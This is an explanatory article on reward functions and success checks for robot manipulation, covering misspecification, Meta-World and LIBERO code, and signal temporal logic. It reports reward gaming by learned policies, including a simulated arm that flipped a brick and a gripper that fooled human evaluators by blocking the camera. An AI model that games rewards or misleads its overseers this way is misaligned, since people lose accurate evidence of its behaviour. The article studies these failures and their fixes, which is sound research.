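# Reward specification for robotic manipulation: success criteria beyond geometric goals

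## What the robot is scored on and what people want

Reward specification means defining what a robot should achieve in a form that a computer can evaluate. In robotic manipulation, where an arm grasps and moves objects, this is usually code that uses the objects' positions to compute a score or a pass-or-fail result. Engineers use the score to train the robot and the pass-or-fail result to report how well it performs. Most of this code concerns where objects end up, but people who live or work beside a robot care about much more than that.

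A robot arm that carries a full cup of water across a desk, past an open laptop, and sets it on a shelf can leave the cup in the right place and still do the task badly. It may spill a third of the water on the desk, carry the cup directly over the keyboard, push the laptop aside with its elbow, set the cup down hard enough to chip it, or move so oddly that people are afraid to reach for the mouse. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) describe a similar task, in which a household robot should move a glass of water upright, without jerks, and at a safe distance from electronic devices. They made an early attempt to learn preferences that "go beyond simple geometric criteria".

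Mishaps of this sort are easy to find. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in cluttered scenes, includes a robot that knocks over a bottle while carrying something else, and another that hits the shelf while moving a drink. They also occur in attempts that count as successes. Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, gathered about 2,300 recordings of real robots from 23 sources and found that 38.9% of the successful attempts involved some harm, a repeated try at a step, or both. (Several of the sources are collections of robot failures, so this is no estimate for a typical robot. An AI model applied the labels, and people reviewed half of them.)

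### Reward, return and success check

The program that controls the arm is the policy. It is usually a neural network, and it turns what the robot senses into the next action, many times a second. One complete attempt, from the start to success or time-out, is a rollout. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number after every step of the rollout, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of those numbers:

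G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot gets a sparse reward only when it reaches the goal. A dense reward grades progress at every step, for instance by increasing as the cup gets nearer to the shelf. Dense rewards are harder to write but easier to learn from, because an untrained policy almost never puts a cup on a shelf by accident and so would almost always receive zero from a sparse reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 on arrival, the return is 0.37 if the cup arrives at step 100 and 0.14 if it arrives at step 200. Discounting therefore favours moving quickly, even with a full cup and even if the designer never specified speed.

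The success check is a separate piece of code that labels each rollout a success or a failure, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that pass. *Introduction to Task Building*, the tutorial for the widely used simulation framework ManiSkill, uses the example of a robot pushing a cube towards a marked circle. The rollout succeeds when the horizontal distance between the cube and the circle's centre is smaller than the circle's radius. This is a geometric goal condition, one that uses only positions, angles, distances and contacts. For the cup, the condition might be "cup within 30 mm of the mark on the shelf, gripper open", which a half-empty cup would also meet.

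The reward and the success check are easy to confuse, partly because programmers often build one from the other. If a ManiSkill task has no dense reward, the framework can make a sparse one from the success check, with +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists treating the reward as the only measure of a system as a common mistake, because the reward is for training and the metrics are for people to judge the system by. But metrics are also code that somebody wrote, and both they and the reward stand in for the intended criteria, meaning everything a person would consider in deciding whether the robot did the job well.

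The intention, the reward and the success check all differ in one small task from robosuite, another simulation toolkit, in which two arms lift a pot by its handles. The intention, according to the written description, is to raise the pot above a certain height while keeping it level. The reward function gives full reward if the pot is up and within 30° of level, and none if it is up and tilted further. The success check tests only whether the pot is more than 10 cm above the table, so a lift at 45° gets no reward but still counts as a success. Training on this reward encourages a policy to keep the pot fairly level, but a policy trained some other way could spill the pot's contents and still have the same success rate.

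The intended criteria are the hardest of the three to pin down. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, and they point out that a robot told to wash a cup can complete every motion correctly without getting the cup clean. Cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. More formally, Jain and colleagues assume that the user has a scoring function s\*(x, y), which gives the value of a trajectory y in a context x (the objects, the people, the room), and that nobody can observe this function directly. Users cannot state its values as numbers and can only indicate that one trajectory is better than another.

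People also differ slightly in what they want. Two annotators each compared 200 pairs of rollouts for Navasardyan and colleagues, and they preferred the same rollout 88% of the time. Some mismatch between the reward and any one person's wishes is therefore unavoidable, though it seems unlikely that much of the disagreement is about outcomes like getting water on a laptop.

### Three kinds of misspecification

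Misspecification occurs when the reward function or success check doesn't match the intended criteria. It comes in three kinds, and each needs a different fix.

The mildest is a wrong threshold, where the code tests the right criterion but sets the limit in the wrong place. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEval*, built a benchmark for two-armed robots because counts of successes and failures hide differences in how well a robot carries out a task. The success check in its *Lift Pot* task limits tilt to 20°. A pot held at 25° fails that check, but in robosuite's pot-lifting task it passes and earns the full reward. The right limit depends on how full the pot is, and neither benchmark's code includes that information.

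A criterion can also be missing. If the code for the cup task never refers to the laptop, adjusting the existing numbers will not protect it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists rollouts that standard checks accept even though the robot slams a bottle into the shelf, sweeps a salt shaker off the counter, or holds a cup so tilted that liquid would spill. A rollout that passes the success check but breaks a safety requirement on the way is an unsafe success. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark, counts these separately. It also counts safe failures, since an arm that never touches anything breaks no rules. For example, leaving the cup where it was keeps the laptop dry but does not complete the task.

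The third kind is a wrong weight, which arises wherever code adds several criteria into one number. One example is the quality score in *RoboGrade*, whose formula is public. A completed task starts at 5 points and loses 2 for severe harm. An unfinished task starts at 4 times the share of milestones achieved. If the robot puts the cup on the shelf but ruins the laptop on the way, it scores 3 points. If it lifts the cup, achieving one of two milestones, and then stops without spilling the water, it scores 2. Most laptop owners would prefer the second outcome. Navasardyan and colleagues tuned their weights on people's reactions to sample scores, and they note that safety-critical uses may need different ones. A pass/fail check has no such weights to get wrong, because failing any one of its criteria fails the task and the criteria it omits don't affect the result.

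*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) presents an earlier, more general and somewhat different scheme with three kinds of error. The first is misweighting, which is again the wrong weight. In an "ontological" error, the reward measures something else in place of what matters, such as average traffic speed instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right thing over too small a region or period. The paper counts ignoring one of the true costs as an ontological error, so an omitted laptop would belong there, while a check that looks at the cup only in the final instant has an error of scope.

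They also trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Performance on the true objective suffered with one of the four misweighted rewards and four of the other five. With only nine cases and no robot arms, these results prove little about manipulation. Still, the difference makes sense, because an underweighted criterion has some influence on behaviour, unlike a missing one.

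*Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead calls a reward function misspecified when the resulting policy fails the user's expectations. By that standard, omitting the laptop from the reward function does not matter as long as the arm happens to stay clear of it. The broader definition counts the omission as a fault from the start, one that somebody will discover when the laptop is moved. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats misspecification as a matter of degree and measures how well a reward function preserves people's preferences between behaviours.

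### What a gap does under two kinds of training

Reinforcement learning optimises the coded reward, so whatever the code omits shapes the behaviour directly. Say there are two routes to the shelf, a straight one over the laptop and a longer one around it. Both end with the cup in place and both collect the same sparse reward. The straight one collects it sooner, and after discounting it has the higher return. An algorithm that discovers both routes should settle on the one over the keyboard, and it will have done its job properly. (Reward exploitation, where a policy collects reward without doing the task at all, is the extreme form.)

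This matters more than it did a few years ago because reinforcement learning is now used to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *π_RL* (2025) describes such training on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, where the simulator returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. On the suite of long tasks, the success rate rose from 43.9% to 94.0%. The success check is also the reward here, so any criterion it omits is missing from both training and evaluation.

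Imitation learning works without a reward. People steer the arm through the task, and the policy learns to reproduce their actions. Someone carrying a full cup keeps it upright and goes round the laptop without being told to, so the demonstrations reflect some of the intended criteria. The policy learns these criteria imperfectly because training typically penalises the distance between its action and the demonstrated one, whatever the consequences. A two-centimetre slip beside the laptop gets the same penalty as one in open air. Fan and colleagues suggest that the unsafe successes they found arose partly because the policies minimise errors in actions or endpoints, without accounting for contact force or tilt.

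Omissions from the success check still affect imitation learning, mainly through selection. Developers train several versions of a policy, keep the one with the highest success rate and publish that rate, and others then build on that policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that any performance metric ranks policies, and that a different metric will typically rank them differently. This applies equally when people choose a policy by reading a leaderboard.

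Selection can also happen earlier, among the demonstrations. In simulation, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 1,926 rollouts of an existing policy putting objects into a basket while they deliberately disturbed it. They then trained new policies on different selections of equal total length, including one of only successes and one of the rollouts with the highest quality scores. More than half of the rollouts in the successes-only sets contained harm or a retry. With about 12,000 time steps of data, the policy trained on successes alone caused harm in 40.1% of its test rollouts, compared with 31.9% for the policy trained on the high scorers. The latter also succeeded more often (95.9% against 91.4%). With about 47,000 steps, the harm rates were closer, at 32.5% and 30.4%. A success check that ignores mishaps therefore lets them into the training data, and the policy copies them, at least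 while data are scarce.

The little evidence available does not show that policies trained by reinforcement learning are more careless than those trained by imitation, despite the reasons above to expect it. Fan and colleagues tested sixteen policies trained by imitation and two trained by reinforcement learning on LIBERO, and measured the share of rollouts that broke none of their safety requirements. The two reinforcement learning policies scored 76.4% and 78.2%, in the middle of the range for the other sixteen (71.8% to 82.0%). Two policies are too few to settle the question, and the *π_RL* method starts from models already trained by imitation, so any care they learned from people may survive the later training.

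### Why geometric conditions became the norm

A simulator must compute every object's position and orientation to work out what happens next, so a success check that uses them takes almost no extra computation. ManiSkill's cube check is a single comparison, which the framework evaluates after every step and for many copies of the scene at once. It always returns the same result for the same state, and it needs no human observer. Modern benchmarks depend on this automation because they involve so many rollouts. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes a usual LIBERO evaluation as 50 rollouts of each task, each stopped when the simulator reports success or time runs out. Fan and colleagues scored 22,500 rollouts in all, which would take a human judge 375 hours at one minute each.

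A fixed check also keeps results comparable from one year to the next. For this reason, Fan and colleagues left the benchmarks' success checks unchanged and reported their own safety measures alongside them.

Ease of measurement only partly explains why success is defined by final position, because the same simulators also compute tilt and contact force, and Fan and colleagues could read both from ordinary rollouts. Deciding what to require is harder. A final position needs one condition per task, but the permissible tilt of a cup depends on what is in it, and a robot sliding a bottle into a wine rack has to tilt the bottle. Other criteria, such as whether anything actually spilled, require signals that the standard benchmarks do not supply.

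Fan and colleagues write, "Nothing in current training or evaluation penalizes an unsafe path to the goal." This is close to true of common practice, though robosuite's tilt condition and RoboEval's rule that the pot must not hit the cabinets are exceptions. A June 2026 survey, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, still found that most manipulation benchmarks measure the final outcome, which often does not reveal unsafe behaviour along the way.

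## How a hand-coded reward is built and how training exploits it

A dense reward for moving an object usually follows the stages of the task. The robot gets a little reward for bringing its gripper to the object, more for grasping and lifting it, still more as the object nears the goal, and the most once it arrives.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested the terms one at a time. Their simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. It never learned the task when the only reward was 1 for a finished stack. With a further 0.25 for lifting the brick, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding 0.125 for reaching the brick sped this up a good deal, but the arm still learned nothing beyond the grasp. The arm learned to stack only after the researchers also made the reward rise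 smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

### A pick-and-place reward, term by term

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents 50 simulated tasks for a single arm and gives a reward formula for each. The pick-and-place formula in the paper's 2021 revision uses only the positions of the object (o), the gripper (h), its two finger pads and the target (t), the starting positions of the object and gripper, and a number g for how far the gripper is open or closed.

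Most of the terms rely on a tolerance function L, which turns a distance x into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 as long as x is within some limit b. Beyond the limit it falls off:

L = 1 / (1 + 9d²), where d = (x − b) / m

The margin m sets how gradual the fall is. At one margin past the limit, the score is down to 0.1.

**Reach and grasp.** A "caging" score C measures how well the fingers surround the object. It combines one tolerance score for each finger pad and one for the gripper's alignment in the other two directions. To combine scores, the formula uses the Hamacher product, a kind of soft "and" that is high only when both of its inputs are high:

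H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

The grasping term K is then

K = ½C while C is 0.97 or less
K = ½(C + H(C, g)) once C is above 0.97

so the robot gets nothing for closing its gripper until the object is between the fingers.

**Lift and move.** Let P be the tolerance score for the distance between object and target, with a limit of 5 cm and a margin equal to the distance at the start. The robot gets an extra amount A when the object is within 2 cm of the gripper, g is above zero and the object's height is above 1 cm:

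A = 1 + 5P (otherwise A = 0)

**Success bonus.** The full reward at each step is

R = A + H(K, P) while the object is more than 5 cm from the target
R = 10 once it is within 5 cm

For an object that starts 30 cm from the target, and a gripper with a perfect hold on it, the formula gives these values:

| Moment | P | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper around the object, still open | 0.14 | 0.12 |
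| Gripper closed on the object | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Object just lifted | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Object 15 cm from the target | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Object 6 cm from the target | 0.99 | 6.94 |
| Object within 5 cm of the target | 1 | 10 |

The reward increases thirteenfold when the object leaves the table, rises steadily as the object moves toward the target, and jumps again when it arrives. A rollout lasts 500 steps, and the robot receives a reward of 10 for each step the object is at the target.

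### What the formula leaves out

The pick-and-place formula ignores every object except the one the robot is moving. It also ignores that object's tilt, the force of the grip, the force of the landing, the speed and the route. A cup that arrives upside down earns the same 10 per step as one that arrives upright. Within 5 cm of the target, the reward no longer depends on the gripper, so a cup that the arm has knocked into place also earns this reward for as long as it stays there.

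Some of the missing information was available in the 39 numbers that a Meta-World policy receives at each step. These include the object's orientation, so the programmers could have added a tilt term in a line or two. They did so for the assembly, disassembly and hammering tasks, where the reward is lower when the object isn't level. The rewards for placing something on a shelf and inserting a peg penalize collisions with the shelf or the box, and one version of pick-and-place with a wall in the way rewards the robot for first going to a point above the wall. But all these terms help the robot finish the task, since a tilted nut won't slide onto its peg and an arm that has run into the shelf can't put anything on it. None of them protects a bystander object, meaning one that the task gives the robot no reason to move.

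The omissions were partly deliberate. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that the revised rewards were meant to be "minimally opinionated", meaning that the robot should not make any motion, such as rising to clear an obstacle, that obviously came from the reward function and not from the success criterion. The original formulas had included a step for lifting the gripper above any walls. The revised rewards were also meant to depend only on the current state, which rules out a lasting deduction for an earlier mishap, such as a spill, unless the state records it.

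These aims are sensible for a benchmark that tests whether different learning algorithms can find their own way to the goal. They are less suitable for a robot in somebody's home study. Even a reward function with no term for the route can give one route a higher total reward than another.

### The cup task in numbers

Suppose the reward at each step of carrying the cup to the shelf is minus the distance to the goal in metres. The cup starts 0.5 m away, and the distance falls evenly to zero. The straight path over the laptop takes 20 steps at an average distance of 0.25 m, for a total reward of about −5. The detour around the laptop takes 30 steps at the same average distance, for a total of about −7.5, so a policy that maximises this reward carries the cup over the laptop.

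Discounting at 0.99 per step changes the totals to about −4.7 and −6.8, but their order stays the same. Assuming that the distance to the goal falls evenly also makes the detour's total look better than it would be if the cup first moved sideways. The cup would then stay nearly half a metre from the goal for several steps, and its undiscounted total would be worse than −7.5.

So although the reward function omits this criterion, it gives the risky path 2.5 more points, and any penalty for crossing the laptop would have to be larger than that to change the outcome. Nobody chose this figure, which results from penalising distance at every step. At the 20 steps per second of Popov and colleagues' simulation, the robot risks the laptop to save half a second.

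Meta-World's formula has the same bias even though its rewards are positive. The detour replaces ten steps at the target, worth 10 points each, with ten extra steps of carrying, worth about 2 to 7 points each, so it lowers the total by about 30 to 80 points. That is small beside the nearly 5,000 points available in a rollout, and an imperfect learning algorithm might not detect the difference, but the formula still favors the shorter route, towards the laptop.

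There is a way to write a dense reward without this bias. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain, rewards for intermediate progress can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives every state a value Φ, and rewards the robot at each step for the change in that value:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. When the discounted rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel and only the starting distance remains. Both routes then total exactly 0.5, however long they take. The shaping therefore favors neither route, and the choice depends on whatever other reward the robot gets. A discounted bonus for arrival is again worth more on the shorter route.

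### The brick that the robot flipped

The robot in the cup example at least delivers the cup, but a gap in the reward function can also allow outright reward exploitation. The best-known case in manipulation comes from Popov and colleagues' Lego experiments.

The aim was for a robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the robot was not touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table whether the red brick sits on the blue one or lies upside down on the table. Turning the brick over is much easier than lifting, aligning and lowering it into place, and the arm learned to turn it over.

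Krakovna and colleagues list the conditions that would have closed the gap. The red brick's top face has to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are purely geometric and much easier to specify than "don't frighten the person at the desk", but the designers still left out something a child playing with the bricks would have taken for granted.

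The original paper describes the fault a little differently, as a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Under the published reward, the brick counts as grasped if it is more than 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that it can only be that high if the arm is holding it. But if the code measures the height of a point on the brick's underside, the arm can raise that point without grasping the brick, by tipping it over.

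Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing the reward. In one, the reaching and grasping terms led the arm to learn a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. A policy that is still clumsy would then be giving up a steady reward for one that it may not get.

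The flipped brick was a bug in development, which retellings often leave out. The researchers saw it, corrected the reward and got policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The case is good evidence that such gaps are easy to create, but weaker evidence that they survive into finished systems, at least when the result looks absurd to anyone watching. The error is much easier to miss when a robot carries a cup over a laptop and delivers it safely, particularly if the simulation has no liquid in the cup.

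The same paper also has a partial remedy, which is to use fewer shaping terms. When Popov and colleagues started each rollout at a random point along a successful attempt by an already trained policy, the arm learned to stack from the sparse reward alone in under a million steps of experience. A reward with a single term offers fewer opportunities for exploitation, but it contains no more information about laptops.

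Krakovna and colleagues also argue that better learning algorithms increase the need for accurate rewards. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly faulty reward, so it may end up closer to what the designer wanted than a strong algorithm would.

### The grasp that fooled the person watching

Rewards learned from human judgements can also have gaps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the one that showed better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

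OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people compare its attempts. The robot instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The evaluators approved because they couldn't judge depth from a flat picture. This required no intent to deceive, since hovering in front of the object was easier than grasping it and still won the comparisons. The team solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

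In the Lego case the code measured the wrong point on the brick, whereas the people judging the false grasp lacked coordinates that the simulator had all along. Comparing those coordinates would have exposed the false grasp at once. Christiano and colleagues found the same limitation in simulated robots that walk, swim or hop. The standard rewards for these robots penalize large joint torques, but the researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque.

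Both cases date from 2017 and took place in simulation. McLean and colleagues report a less dramatic problem with Meta-World's original rewards. For some tasks, optimising the reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate. The unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues counted in 2026 are also less dramatic, since those robots completed their tasks but did so carelessly.

### When an incomplete reward is safe to optimise

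Every reward function leaves something out, so it would help to know which omissions matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simple model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation converges, it converges to a state where every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have converged.

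The same reasoning applies to the cup task, where the detour scores 2.5 points less than the straight path. Suppose the detour keeps the cup 20 cm clear of the laptop and the loss grows evenly with clearance. Each centimetre then lowers the score by 0.125 points, with no reward for the added clearance, so an optimiser has the same reason to give up every centimetre.

The second theorem gives conditions under which gains in the mentioned attributes cannot make up for losses in the unmentioned ones. Roughly, if a person's utility cannot stay high while any attribute goes to an extreme, and if the neglected attributes can fall far enough, then optimising an incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level. In the paper's worked example, a system that recommends content, true utility rises at first and then drops. One would expect something similar with the cup, because early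 training teaches the robot to deliver it, which people want, and later training shortens the route.

The model is too pessimistic about manipulation in two respects. First, rollouts are short and damage is limited, because a laptop loses no further value once it is ruined. Second, some criteria don't conflict with speed. Holding a mug level may take no extra time, in which case tilting it doesn't change the reward, and chance in training determines whether the robot keeps it level. The theorem applies most directly to criteria that do require extra time or effort, such as keeping clear of other objects, moving gently and setting objects down softly.

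Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take a more abstract approach. They call the written reward a proxy for the true one. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, changing the policy can raise the score while making the behavior worse. By this definition, the distance reward for the cup is hackable, where π is the detour and π′ is the straight path.

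Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the reward includes. A reward that counts travel time but omits the laptop fails this test, because the laptop matters more than half a second of travel.

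Simple cases like the three rooms are misleading because real policies behave partly at random. Suppose a person values leaving the cup where it is at 0, the route over the laptop at 4 and the detour at 10, while the proxy values are 0, 9 and 10. The two rankings agree. But a policy that takes the detour half the time and otherwise leaves the cup alone averages 5 on both scales. The person prefers this policy to the route over the laptop, which they value at 4, even though the route scores much higher on the proxy, at 9. Half-trained policies are often unreliable in this way.

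Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can use any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

This standard is very demanding, as they acknowledge. A reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, even if training never goes near either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward with respect to that policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to what a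 robotics team would want to know. A team that starts with a policy trained by imitation, which has picked up some care from its human demonstrators, can use that policy as the reference and ask whether reinforcement learning has made the robot worse.

### The written reward as evidence

A reward can work well in the conditions its author tested and fail when something new appears. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), a physical arm learned to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours. When the stacking policy was then run with an obstacle in the way, the arm hit the obstacle every time.

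In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so a written reward is informative about those situations and much less so about others.

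In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features of the robot's behaviour, such as total distance to the goal or number of times the cup crosses a laptop. The robot knows the written weights w̃ and the training environment M̃, and it works out how probable different true weights w are:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it is given the written reward. φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β represents how competent the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) corrects for weights under which almost any written reward would have looked good.

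Suppose the designer of the cup reward tested it only on an empty desk. The number of laptop crossings was then zero whatever the robot did, so the weight on crossings drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot keeps its prior belief about that weight. If that prior allows a penalty of anywhere from 0 to 10 points per crossing, the straight path is worth between −5 and −15, and the detour is worth −7.5 regardless. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case therefore takes the detour, without any instruction about laptops.

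The result of this calculation depends as much on the context in which the designer tested the reward as on the reward itself. If a laptop had been on the desk during testing, and the designer had watched the cup pass over it and left the reward unchanged, that would be evidence that passing over the laptop doesn't matter much.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where a mobile robot has to reach a target. The designer writes a reward for a map with dirt and grass, and the robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through the lava. One that combines inverse reward design with cautious planning goes around it, even when it has no lava detector and has to work from raw observations.

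A world with four types of terrain is much simpler than a cluttered room with a robot arm. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the paper relies on approximations. The robot also needs a reasonable prior over true rewards, and a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes one is available. The method also makes the robot cautious around everything its designer didn't test, harmful or not. It would carry the cup around a magazine as carefully as around a laptop, and a new tablecloth could make every route across the desk look dangerous.

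## How a success check is built, and errors from its thresholds and timing

A success check is easier to specify than a reward function because it only has to detect that a task is finished, not guide the robot there. The designer still has to turn an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate" into numbers, by deciding how far off-centre the mug may be and when to check.

### From an instruction to a goal predicate

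The *LIBERO* benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of each of its 130 tasks as one or more predicates joined by "and". A predicate is a statement about the scene that is either true or false. Some predicates concern a single object, such as Open(drawer), and others relate two objects, such as On(mug, plate) or In(bowl, drawer).

Each predicate is a short piece of code with numerical limits. The RoboVerse project rewrote LIBERO's checks for another simulator, got matching verdicts on all 130 tasks, and documented what the code tests. "In" means the object is inside an invisible box, with an extra centimetre of slack at the bottom. "Open" and "closed" have separate thresholds with a gap between them, so a drawer can be neither. For a mug to be "on" a plate, the mug must touch the plate, its centre must be above the plate's centre, and the two centres must be less than 30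 mm apart horizontally.

The instruction contains none of these numbers. The conditions also don't include the mug's orientation or the gripper, so a mug lying on its side or still held by the robot can count as "on" the plate.

The check runs after every control step, or 20 times a second in LIBERO. According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on LIBERO's long tasks, the rollout ends as a success the first time the check passes, even if the robot has further actions queued. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide for users of a robot-training toolkit, calls its metric "success_once". OmniGibson's *predicate_goal* code applies the same stopping rule to household tasks in BEHAVIOR, another benchmark.

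Stopping the simulation at the first pass would also affect the reward. Liu and colleagues define a rollout's return as the sum of the goal predicate over all steps, so without early stopping, a robot that keeps the mug on the plate gets a higher return than one whose mug touches it for a twentieth of a second. With early stopping, the return can't exceed 1, and both robots get the same.

Some evaluations wait longer before checking for success. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) tests its conditions at the end of the rollout, including that the hand has let go of the object, defined as pressing on it with less than 0.1 newtons of force. The original *ManiSkill* (2021) benchmark required a pushed chair to be within 15 cm of its target, stay upright, and remain still for a while. In the real-robot tests of *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a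 mug had to remain inside a six-inch square after all motion stopped. Even after waiting, an evaluation needs thresholds. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) counted an espresso cup as correctly placed if it stood upright on its saucer with the handle within 15° of the required direction.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. It can distinguish a mug that touched the plate from one that stayed there. Fan and colleagues used it to write their safety requirements. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that monitors STL requirements while a policy runs in a simulator.

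An STL predicate has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the set of measurements at one moment. For the 30 mm limit, f is 30 minus the distance in millimetres. The value of f is the robustness score, written ρ. A positive score means that the rollout meets the requirement and a negative one means that it doesn't, while the size of the score gives the margin. Scores for longer requirements follow from a few rules:

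ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)
ρ(A and B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
ρ(always A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) in the time window
ρ(at some point A) = the largest value of ρ(A) in the time window

An "and" condition takes the lowest score among its parts. An "always" condition takes the lowest score over its time window, and an "at some point" condition takes the highest. In SPECOLA the window covers the recent past, such as the last second, so the tool can compute scores while the robot is still moving.

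Suppose a simplified check has two predicates. A requires the mug to be within 30 mm of the plate's centre, and B requires the gap between mug and plate to be no more than 5 mm. A robot lowers the mug onto the plate and then picks it up again (all values are in millimetres):

| Step | Distance from centre | Gap | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | −30 | −95 | −95 |
| 2 | 22 | 40 | +8 | −35 | −35 |
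| 3 | 20 | 2 | +10 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 | 21 | 0 | +9 | +5 | +5 |
| 5 | 24 | 27 | +6 | −22 | −22 |

The rollout passes under "at some point (A and B)", which scores +5, the highest value in the last column. It fails under "always (A and B)" over the last three steps, which scores −22. LIBERO uses an "at some point" rule, so it would have stopped the rollout at step 3 and recorded a success before the mug left the plate.

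The size of a score is harder to interpret when the predicates have different units. If one has a margin of 4 mm and the other a margin of 10°, the rule for "and" returns the smaller number, 4, even though millimetres and degrees can't be compared directly. The sign is still correct, but the size is meaningful only if both quantities are on a common scale.

### Good placements on the wrong side of a threshold

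Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts per task in the cases they describe. They wrote the benchmark's goals in signal temporal logic (STL), so a positive score matches a LIBERO success and the score's magnitude measures the margin of success or failure.

In one task, the robot has to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket. A policy called VLA-Adapter placed the pudding just inside the basket, away from the middle, and passed by 0.056 mm. Another policy, OpenVLA, left it in what looks like much the same position, less than the pudding's width away, and failed by 14.9 mm. VLA-Adapter's best rollout passed by 57.9 mm. In OpenVLA's worst, the robot put a carton of juice in the basket instead and missed by 448.5 mm. VLA-Adapter passed 46 times and OpenVLA 26 times, but a success rate counts the near miss and the juice carton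 equally as failures.

Any threshold will separate some nearly identical rollouts, so the pudding case alone doesn't show that this one is wrong. A threshold distorts results more when one policy's rollouts cluster just beyond it, as happened in a task where the robot has to put two mugs on two plates. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 rollouts. π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 45, and all five of its failures were within 4 mm of the threshold. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that both mugs were resting on their plates in all five. Counting these rollouts as successes raises π0.5's success rate from 90% to 100%, the same as VLA-Adapter's.

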